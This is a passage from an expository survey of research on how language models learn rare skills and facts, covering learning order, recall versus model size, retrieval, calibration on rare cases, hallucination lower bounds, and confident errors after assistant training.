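The two problems call for different remedies. If the model has no room for the task, adding that skill pushes out another. If it has room, the developer can provide more examples. In the OLMo experiments, making the comparison task ten times as common brought the smaller models back to roughly the same curve as the larger ones, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than training a larger model.

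### Other influences on the order

Skills also depend on one another. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that a network next learns the available skill with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity:

$$\omega_q(I) = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q(I)}$$

Here *p*_q is the share of inputs that require skill *q*, and *κ*_q(*I*) is how hard that skill is to learn for a network that already has the set of skills *I*. For example, *x*⁸ may be hard for a network to learn directly but much easier once the network can square a number, because squaring *x* three times gives *x*⁸. A network can therefore learn a rare skill early if it has already learned common skills that make up most of the rare one.

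On 64 independent artificial tasks, frequency predicted the order of learning well, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time the network took to learn it. Frequency alone did not determine the order when tasks built on one another. Networks learned a component before the composite task when the composite came up 1.1 times as often, but mostly learned the composite first when it came up five times as often. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

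In one experiment, a network learned to write numbers in words from only 300 examples. It got 84.9 percent of a balanced set of numbers right, but only 61.7 percent of those with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which the training set hardly covered. Training it to also imitate the intermediate steps of a second network, which was built around a hand-written program for the task, raised these figures to 94.7 and 89.0 percent. The gap could therefore be narrowed without a larger model, but this required someone who knew the correct procedure.

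Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked at whether real language models learn skills in a common order. They measured how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters performed on 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models learned copying first, and learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The order in which they reached 80 percent accuracy on the tasks was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

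In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three, all of which involved identifying the first letter of a word, it emerged before both. The agreement between models was also much lower when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which may have raised the correlations if several models failed to learn the same tasks. The study still suggests that the order of learning is fairly predictable for simple skills, most of which are much more common than those in the tail.

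A rare skill may also take less time to learn than its frequency suggests. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent tasks, one with a tenth of the weight of the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times. The network began to improve quickly on it just as it finished learning the common one, which they call the domino effect.

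The effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, each change is proportional to the error signal, so a task a tenth as common takes about ten times as long to learn. Another method moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses the signal only to choose the direction. The common task then determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it, and then the network learns the rare task at full speed. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between the two.

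The researchers summarize the competition in an equation for *u*ᵢ, the part of skill *i* that the network has yet to learn:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

*N*₀ stands for training effort that benefits no skill, and it increases with noise and with smaller batches. Once the network has learned the common skills, their terms drop out of the sum. A skill with a frequency well above *N*₀ then improves at nearly full speed, while one well below *N*₀ still improves at a rate proportional to its frequency. The domino effect should therefore help moderately rare skills much more than extremely rare ones. The equation assumes that skills are independent and does not include the forgetting that Huang and colleagues observed.

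Experiments on rare words show that the rest of the training data matters too. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models of about 150 million parameters, trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. Models had to choose between a correct sentence and one with a wrong word, such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat." Accuracy fell steadily as the words became rarer, by about 21 percentage points for models trained on the smaller dataset and 16 for those trained on the larger one. Accuracy also varied more between model designs on rare words than on common ones, so a test of common words would have missed much of the difference.

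The models trained on 100 million words were better even at words that appeared equally often in both datasets. A model that has learned more of the language can apparently learn more from each example of a rare word. This agrees with Minniti and colleagues' view that existing skills make new ones easier to learn, and it conflicts with the quantization model's assumption that every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. It also gives some support to the view that models that improve in general also improve on rare cases. But all 16 models were about the same size, so the experiment does not show the effect of using a larger model.

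### Consequences do not affect the ranking

These theories rank skills by how often they come up, how much they reduce the loss or how hard they are to learn. None includes the stakes, meaning how much harm results if a decision based on the prediction is wrong, because ordinary training on average loss ignores them. Suppose recognizing a dangerous drug combination and recognizing an obscure verse form are equally hard to learn and reduce the loss by the same amount per use. If the verse form comes up ten times as often, the model will probably learn it first.

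Developers can change the order in which a model learns skills by changing its training data. In the example with 1,000 learned skills, a skill that comes up once in 10 million inputs would have to become about 200 times as common to be learned next. At a modest scale, Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster. But they chose those texts for their effect on average loss. A developer who wants to prioritize rare skills by their consequences has to know which ones matter and have examples of them.

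## Whether larger models learn rare facts

Rare facts are a clearer test than rare skills of whether scale helps with rare cases, because a model usually cannot work out a rare fact from common ones. If larger models correctly answer more questions about facts that few documents mention, then scale does help.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

To test this, researchers need to know how often each fact appeared in training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated this for models whose training text is public. They indexed 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognizes the names of people, places and things. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. When they checked one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent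 of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

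People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that the rarer questions were not simply harder. It was also not enough for both names in a pair, such as Dante and Florence, to be famous separately. When a pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names did not predict accuracy.

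To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions from the training data, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly missed those too. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse in general, which may explain some of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that models learn facts from these documents, but the evidence is weakest for the rarest facts.

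Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they found that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialized system, though in their introduction they give the figure as a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Even the smaller figure is nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Gathering more text did not look much more promising, because facts that were rare in one large dataset were usually rare in the others.

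### Recall in newer models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, repeated the comparison between size and recall with much newer models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. Li used six models of increasing capability to sort the questions, putting each one in the tier of the weakest model that could answer it and dropping any that a weaker model answered but a stronger one missed. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7.

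Li then tested 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on the 1,311 questions that remained after a check for ambiguity. Average accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91 percent of the variation between models.

Much of that slope follows from how Li built the test. By construction, the sorting model with half a billion parameters answers tier 1, and the one with a trillion answers tiers 1 to 5. Accuracy therefore has to rise by about four sevenths, or 57 points, over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. Other developers' models also fall near the same line, and this finding is more informative than the slope because the construction does not guarantee it.

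The gains in each tier show where additional size helps:

| Tier | Weakest sorting model that answers it | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
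| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Most open models already answer tier 1 questions correctly, so they have little room to improve there. Accuracy rises fastest with size in the middle tiers. In tier 7, a model ten times larger answers only about two more questions in a hundred correctly. The best closed models answer 22 to 28 percent of tier 7 correctly, compared with a median of about 8 percent for all models. Some of those answers are probably correct by chance, and Li found that nine of the questions were too easy for the tier.

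Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of a quadrillion parameters now looks far too pessimistic. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about one six-hundredth of that number, and correctly answers 16.5 percent of tier 6 questions directly and 46.4 percent if it reasons first. Kimi K2.5 missed all of these questions when Li sorted them. The comparison with the forecast is indirect, because the questions differ and Kandpal and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one.

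In the table, recall of facts at a given level of obscurity seems to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. A straight line through the shallow start of that curve overestimates the size needed, which may partly explain the error. The BLOOM models were also trained on little text for their size. The largest models of that time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give BLOOM-176B about 3.5 trillion.

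Better training methods, however, do not seem to have helped small models remember more. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, recall rose by 0.13 points a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not distinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month. Li also found almost no gain on SimpleQA, a fact test that other researchers designed, but only ten models had published scores.

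Recall at a fixed model size may still be improving slightly. The top of the confidence interval is a gain of four points a year, about as much as from making a model 80 percent larger. But if recall at a fixed size is nearly flat, a well-trained small model could match an older, larger model's average loss while knowing fewer rare facts.

### How many facts a model can hold

Li's explanation is that a model can compress a procedure, such as multiplication, but not an arbitrary fact. The founding years of a thousand schools are a thousand separate pieces of information. If a school could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The number of such facts *F* that a model can store is then at most

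$$F \le \frac{cN}{b}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is how many bits each parameter can store and *b* is how many bits each fact takes. Li cites estimates of *c* between 2 and 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold at most about 222 billion founding years.

Any finite model can therefore store only a limited number of facts, and a model ten times larger can store at most ten times as many. People keep opening schools and passing by-laws, so a network of fixed size cannot store every fact that someone may write about. For such facts, the learning problem is misspecified in the strict sense.

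The limit alone does not explain why current models miss so many facts, though. A large model that gives the wrong founding year may well have had enough parameters to store the right one. Li cites an estimate that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Several models are already that large, although they also need parameters for language and reasoning. But training rarely repeats an obscure fact 100 times, and the forgetting that Huang and colleagues observed may erase the fact before it comes up again.

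Mixture-of-experts models offer some evidence that storage matters. They have many more parameters than they use for any one token. Total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variation in their recall, while the number of parameters used per token explained 41 percent.

A model can be missing a million facts with little effect on its average loss. If each fact is a year that comes up once in a billion tokens, and the model guesses evenly among 500 years, its loss is 6.2 nats each time, but all million facts together add only about 0.006 nats per token to the average.

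### Rare facts about famous things

A fact can be rare even if its subject is well known. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years, and grouped the subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For subjects covered by one to five editions, models gave the right name 30 percent of the time and the right year 26 percent. For subjects covered by at least 16, the figures were 73 and 47 percent.

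Accuracy also depends on the kind of subject. Models were about 20 percentage points more accurate on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and 31 points less accurate than expected on those of towns and other places. Li suggests that a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while writers mention the town when discussing its weather, sports clubs and trains.

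Direct questions also miss whatever their designers do not think to ask. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead had models list everything they knew about a subject. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that reference texts supported, and recall, the share of facts in those texts that the model mentioned. In one experiment they grouped 600 subjects by the number of Wikidata statements about them, as a measure of popularity:

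| Model | Measure | Low popularity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

DeepSeek's results fit the expectation that models are better on popular subjects. GPT-5.4 recalled more about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements about them had support. The difference in precision is modest. Each figure comes from 500 statements, so chance could easily produce a gap of three points, though a gap of seven is less likely.

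A model can have lower precision without making more false statements. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the reference texts contradicted only 7 percent of statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 44 percent. The 20 web pages that Giordano and Razniewski collected for each subject contained about 41 percent of the information in a collection of 200 pages. A model that lists many details about a famous person may therefore include true ones that those 20 pages lack.

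GPT-5.4 also seems to keep its precision high on obscure subjects by leaving facts out. In another experiment, it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and its precision on people was 69 percent while its recall was under 14 percent. A model can therefore have high precision on rare subjects despite large gaps in what it has learned, or at least in what it states.

Refusals make those gaps hard to measure, because Li counts a refusal as a miss. In Li's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. But the newer model declined to answer 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for the older one, and it may have known many of the answers.

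Even so, larger models generally did better when they could choose what to say. Among the ten open models in the main experiment, a score combining precision and recall had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. This supports Li's result using subjects that were not sorted by what models of different sizes could answer.

### Scores in late 2026

The best current models correctly answer only about two-thirds of the questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the published results page, at 68 percent, and the next model is Claude Opus 5.5, at 66 percent. Fable 5.1's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answered about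 22 percent of questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Models have improved quickly on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. GPT-5.5 later led the original version with 57 percent accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.1 raised the record to 67 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

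Models do not appear to have benefited much from seeing published questions in training. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. The scores show that the leading models lack many difficult facts. But the results page does not group questions by how often each fact appears in training text, so we cannot tell how much of the problem is due to rarity.

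### Looking facts up

A model that can search does not have to remember every fact. Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can look for the answer there instead of recalling it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts. The models, like the people in the earlier comparison, then did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. Adding three paragraphs from an automatic search also improved accuracy at every level of rarity. These results are strong evidence that the limits of a model's memory need not limit the whole system.

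The search itself can fail, and some methods fail more often on rare subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages for questions about subjects of different frequency:

| Search method | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% |

BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. NV-Embed is a neural network that compares meanings, and it can confuse unfamiliar names that look alike, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX. For RPDR, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network on 22,000 generated questions about little-known subjects. This greatly improved searches for rare subjects, but the right answer was still missing from the top ten passages about a quarter of the time.

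Shared names also cause errors. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. A search for one may return an accurate article about another.

Little or nothing has been published about many subjects. Wikidata lists about 426,000 rivers, but fewer than 41,000 have an English Wikipedia article, and more than half of those articles are very short. Other websites may cover some of the rest. But if nobody has published how high a particular stream rose last spring, a search engine cannot find it, and someone has to measure it or ask a person who saw it.

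A document can also be wrong or out of date. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web, about 95 percent of founding years matched, but only 25 percent of company headquarters did. Wikidata still listed Roku, the streaming company, in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. The checks were small, so the percentages are rough, but they show why a system needs to compare sources for facts that can change.

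Retrieval also helps only if the system searches. Kandpal and colleagues always supplied the passages, but an assistant often has to decide whether to look something up, and it may not detect the gap in its knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski tested GPT-5.4 on 100 things they had made up, with instructions to return an empty list for anything it did not know. It listed facts about 22 of them. Searching only for unfamiliar names would still miss some errors, because a model may get most facts about a famous bridge right and its opening year wrong.

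A system could search before every factual answer, though this would take more time and money. Searching would help when a user asks for a particular fact, but rare facts also matter in tasks where the user doesn't ask about them. For example, an assistant planning a garden party with a bonfire may have access to the town's by-laws but never check them, because nothing in the request suggests that a by-law covers bonfires.

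## Whether models know when they are wrong about rare cases

A system that can look up facts needs a way to decide when to do so, and the obvious one is to use the model's confidence. This works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. Suppose a village school could have opened in any of 500 years. One model spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Another gives 97 percent to a wrong year and spreads the remaining 3 percent over the others.

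| Model | Highest probability | Probability of the true year | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| Confidently wrong | 97% | 0.006% | 9.7 |

A rule could require a model to search or ask a person unless it is more than 90 percent confident in its answer. This would stop the first model from guessing, but the second would still give its wrong answer, even with a threshold of 95 percent. If such questions are rare, the two models have almost the same average loss.

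### Calibration on a rare subgroup

Calibration, like average loss, is an average and can hide errors on rare cases. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, each with 90 percent confidence. It is right on 8,960 of 9,900 questions about common facts and on 40 of 100 questions about rare ones. That makes 9,000 right answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is right only 40 percent of the time on rare facts. The insurer's single accident rate, which was calibrated overall but far too low on ice, is a more extreme case.

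Expected calibration error, the usual summary statistic, has the same weakness. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, it is zero over all questions and 0.5 on the rare ones.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found a gap between confidence and accuracy in models that recommend products. On Amazon data, as the items users were looking for became less popular, the share of Claude's recommendations that matched the catalogue fell from 50 to 40 percent, and Mistral's share fell from 52 to 28 percent. Average stated confidence hardly changed for either model. Withholding the less confident recommendations barely reduced the share of made-up items. Across 48 combinations of data, model and settings, the median reduction was 0.02 percentage points, and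 in 18 of them the share rose.

The pattern is similar for general questions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasizes obscure subjects, and sorted the questions by how often people view the answer's Wikipedia page. Both models were less accurate and worse calibrated on the least-viewed third than on the most-viewed third.

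Models can also be overconfident when they choose popular answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence stayed high whichever option they chose, but their accuracy fell sharply when they chose a very popular one. Rare facts may still be part of the problem, since a model can choose a famous name over an obscure correct answer.

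### Why good learners memorize examples seen once

A model can be both confident and right about a rare case if it has memorized an example of it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that under certain conditions an accurate learner has to do this. Feldman measures how far a learner memorizes the label *yᵢ* of a training example *xᵢ* by comparing training with and without that example:

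$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Here *h* is the trained model. If it labels a photograph of a rare bird correctly 95 percent of the time after training on that photograph, and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85.

In Feldman's theory the data consist of many subpopulations, such as a particular species photographed from a particular angle. After *n* examples, some subpopulations have appeared exactly once. Such an example may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/*n* of the data, in which case memorizing it will help with future cases. Or it may be an outlier that will practically never come up again. One example is not enough to tell which, so the learner does best to fit them all. The theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

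$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \cdot \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here *m* is the number of once-seen training examples that the learner gets wrong, and *α* is the unknown frequency of a subpopulation. The ratio *τ* is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in *n* examples.

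Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and *τ* is about 0.47/*n*. A learner that guesses among ten labels on these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its error is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15 percent.

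The result applies only when the learner cannot work out the label from other examples, which excludes skills such as multiplication. It also assumes that the learner does not know the frequencies in advance, and that fitting one example improves predictions on others in the same subpopulation. The basic version assumes there are no wrong labels, but an extension allows them if the observed label is still the most likely to be right. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing theories do not properly separate valid but unusual examples from noise. This distinction matters because a model that has memorized a false statement may repeat it with full confidence.

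Some indirect evidence for the theorem comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting what a model can memorize. Feldman cites one that reached 82.7 percent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 percent for the same models without the protection. These methods also add noise to training, which could account for part of the difference.

The theorem gives some support to the view that a low average error is good enough, since a learner cannot get close to the lowest average error if it ignores everything it has seen only once. But memorizing examples from subpopulations much rarer than 1/*n* does little to reduce average error, and memorizing cannot help with subpopulations that never appeared in training.

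### The floor on false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts that never appear in the training text. The argument starts from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20 percent of the statements about birthdays in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday, then about 20 percent of such statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

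A calibrated model assigns about 20 percent of its probability to new birthdays, because that is how often they come up. For these birthdays, it cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so about 20 percent of the statements it generates about birthdays will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and may say "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

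$$\text{rate of false answers} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays with *s* at 20 percent and a billion training examples, the floor is 18.9 percent minus *δ*.

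Training on average loss tends to shrink *δ*, the gap between the probability the model gives to answers it rates above a certain threshold and how often those answers occur. If there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum should have closed it. In this setting, then, the false statements are a consequence of predicting well.

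The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* came out, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). The 2025 version assumes that each question's answer is random and independent of the others, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Falsehoods in the training text would probably lead to more errors. The 2023 version does not involve questions, and it assumes that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest.

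*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined the bound in practice. The relationship between once-seen facts, miscalibration and false statements held qualitatively, but its strength varied considerably with the model and the data, so the formula is a poor predictor of exact rates. More data will not necessarily lower the bound. Kalai and Vempala point out that when frequencies follow a power law, the share of items seen once often stays about the same as the dataset grows.

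However, this lower bound applies to how often a model makes false statements, not to how often it makes them confidently. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will nearly always be wrong if it has to name one, but its low confidence shows that the answer is unreliable. A calibrated base model is much more like the ignorant model in the first table than the confidently wrong one. A finished system can also avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database and a calculator that answered "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, though it would not be calibrated in their sense.

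### Incentives to guess

A base model should learn to admit ignorance during the training that turns it into an assistant, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, which is higher than the score for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

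Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question itself and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points.

The mathematics is trivial, as they say, but the argument could still be wrong in assuming that developers optimize for these benchmarks and that the habit of guessing carries over to ordinary use. *KARL* (2026) provides some evidence that developers can reduce false answers by changing the reward. Models trained with right-or-wrong rewards stopped declining questions altogether. A reward that took account of what the model knew reduced false answers on one question set by 38.6 percent for Llama 3.1 and 20.3 percent for Qwen 2.5, compared with prompting alone,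 and accuracy rose slightly.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores wrong answers lower than refusals to answer. Claude Fable 5.1's results on the updated version imply that it declined to answer about 10 percent of the questions. When it did not give the right answer, it was about twice as likely to give a wrong one as to decline.

### Confident errors after further training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with the assistants their developers made from them. The models answered 22,267 trivia questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about better-known subjects. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence as confident errors.

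| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts of right and wrong confident answers. They are more useful than the other columns because the assistants were also confidently right more often. When a base model was at least 95 percent confident, it was right at least 96 percent of the time. The assistants were right only 74 to 90 percent of the time at that level of confidence.

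The exact multiples are uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one of the paper's tables and from 92 to 924 in another. The tables are also inconsistent about whether the assistants were more or less accurate than the base models. But all the direct comparisons between base models and assistants show a large increase in confident errors.

In one version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that the researchers could follow through each stage of training, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training to imitate example answers, 621 after training on which of two answers people or other models had rated higher, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute the second increase to the way preference training keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the other one, however wide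 the gap already is and even if the model has no knowledge of the subject.

They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, not to the chat format used to question assistants. Their own figures make this doubtful, because without the chat format the increase shrank by about half in Mistral-7B and by about 85 percent in LLaMA-3-8B. Some increase remained in every model they tested this way, so the format doesn't explain all of it.

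Discarding the least confident fifth of Mistral-7B's confident answers raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 77.7 percent. Asking the models again, with some randomness in their answers, also helped little, since about 68 percent of confident errors recurred.

The researchers also looked for the true answer among the model's alternatives. They took 500 confident errors from each of two assistants and ranked every possible first token by its probability:

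| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true answer | True answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA (rarer facts) | 42 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA (commoner facts) | 6 | 46% |
| Qwen-8B | PopQA (rarer facts) | 16 | 28% |
| Qwen-8B | TriviaQA (commoner facts) | 5 | 56% |

A system that checked the model's first few candidates could find the right answer about half the time on common facts, but usually could not on rare facts, where it would need an outside source. These ranks cover only confident errors, and the two question sets differ in more than popularity.

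More encouragingly, the model's internal activations still contain some information about the error. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a version of Mistral-7B. Given one right and one wrong answer, both confident, the classifier would rank the right one higher about 80 percent of the time. The researchers also tried limiting how far preference training could widen the gap between answers. After eight passes through the training data, this produced 35 percent fewer confident errors than the standard method, but after one pass it produced only 2 percent fewer.

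All five models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading developers train much larger models with their own methods. Both papers by Kalai reproduce an older OpenAI chart for one large model, GPT-4. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards, but the chart doesn't separate rare facts from common ones.

### How well models hold back

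Models do better on other measurements. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would get one point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer and get 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked how confident it was and gave it a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever it answered "I don't know", they made it guess, to find out what it would have said.

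On PopQA, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 64 percent of the questions it would have got wrong and still answered 81 percent of those it would have got right. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53 percent without instructions to 36 percent with them. Its improvement over a prompt that gave no credit for declining was slightly larger on rare facts (11.9 percentage points) than on common ones (11.1). GPT-4o mini improved by 7.8 points on rare facts and 5.3 on common ones. Both models could therefore distinguish, to some extent, the rare facts they would get right from those they would get wrong, and simple instructions were enough to make them use that ability.

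*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that declining to answer can greatly reduce false statements, even between models with about equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 percent of subjects correctly, but Llama declined more often. It made false statements about 30 percent of subjects, while Gemma made them about 59 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half of the questions, which is safe but not always helpful.

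Stronger models also make few clear mistakes when the prompt leaves open which facts to include. In Giordano and Razniewski's open-ended test, the reference texts contradicted 18 percent of Llama 4 Scout's statements, but under 5 percent of GPT-5.4's and under 3 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Reasoning before answering may help some models recognize what they don't know. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models with short questions on subjects including little-known artworks and research papers. GPT-5.2 declined to answer considerably more often when it reasoned first, especially on niche subjects, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

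Under the payoffs that Zong and colleagues announced, answering is worth more than declining only if the chance of being right is above 70 percent. A model that followed this rule and judged its own chances correctly would be right on at least 70 percent of the questions it answered. GPT-5 mini came fairly close on PopQA, with 64 percent. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder set of factual questions, it answered 74 percent and was right on only 13 percent of those, practically the same as without any instructions.

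## How models with low average error handle rare events and unusual situations

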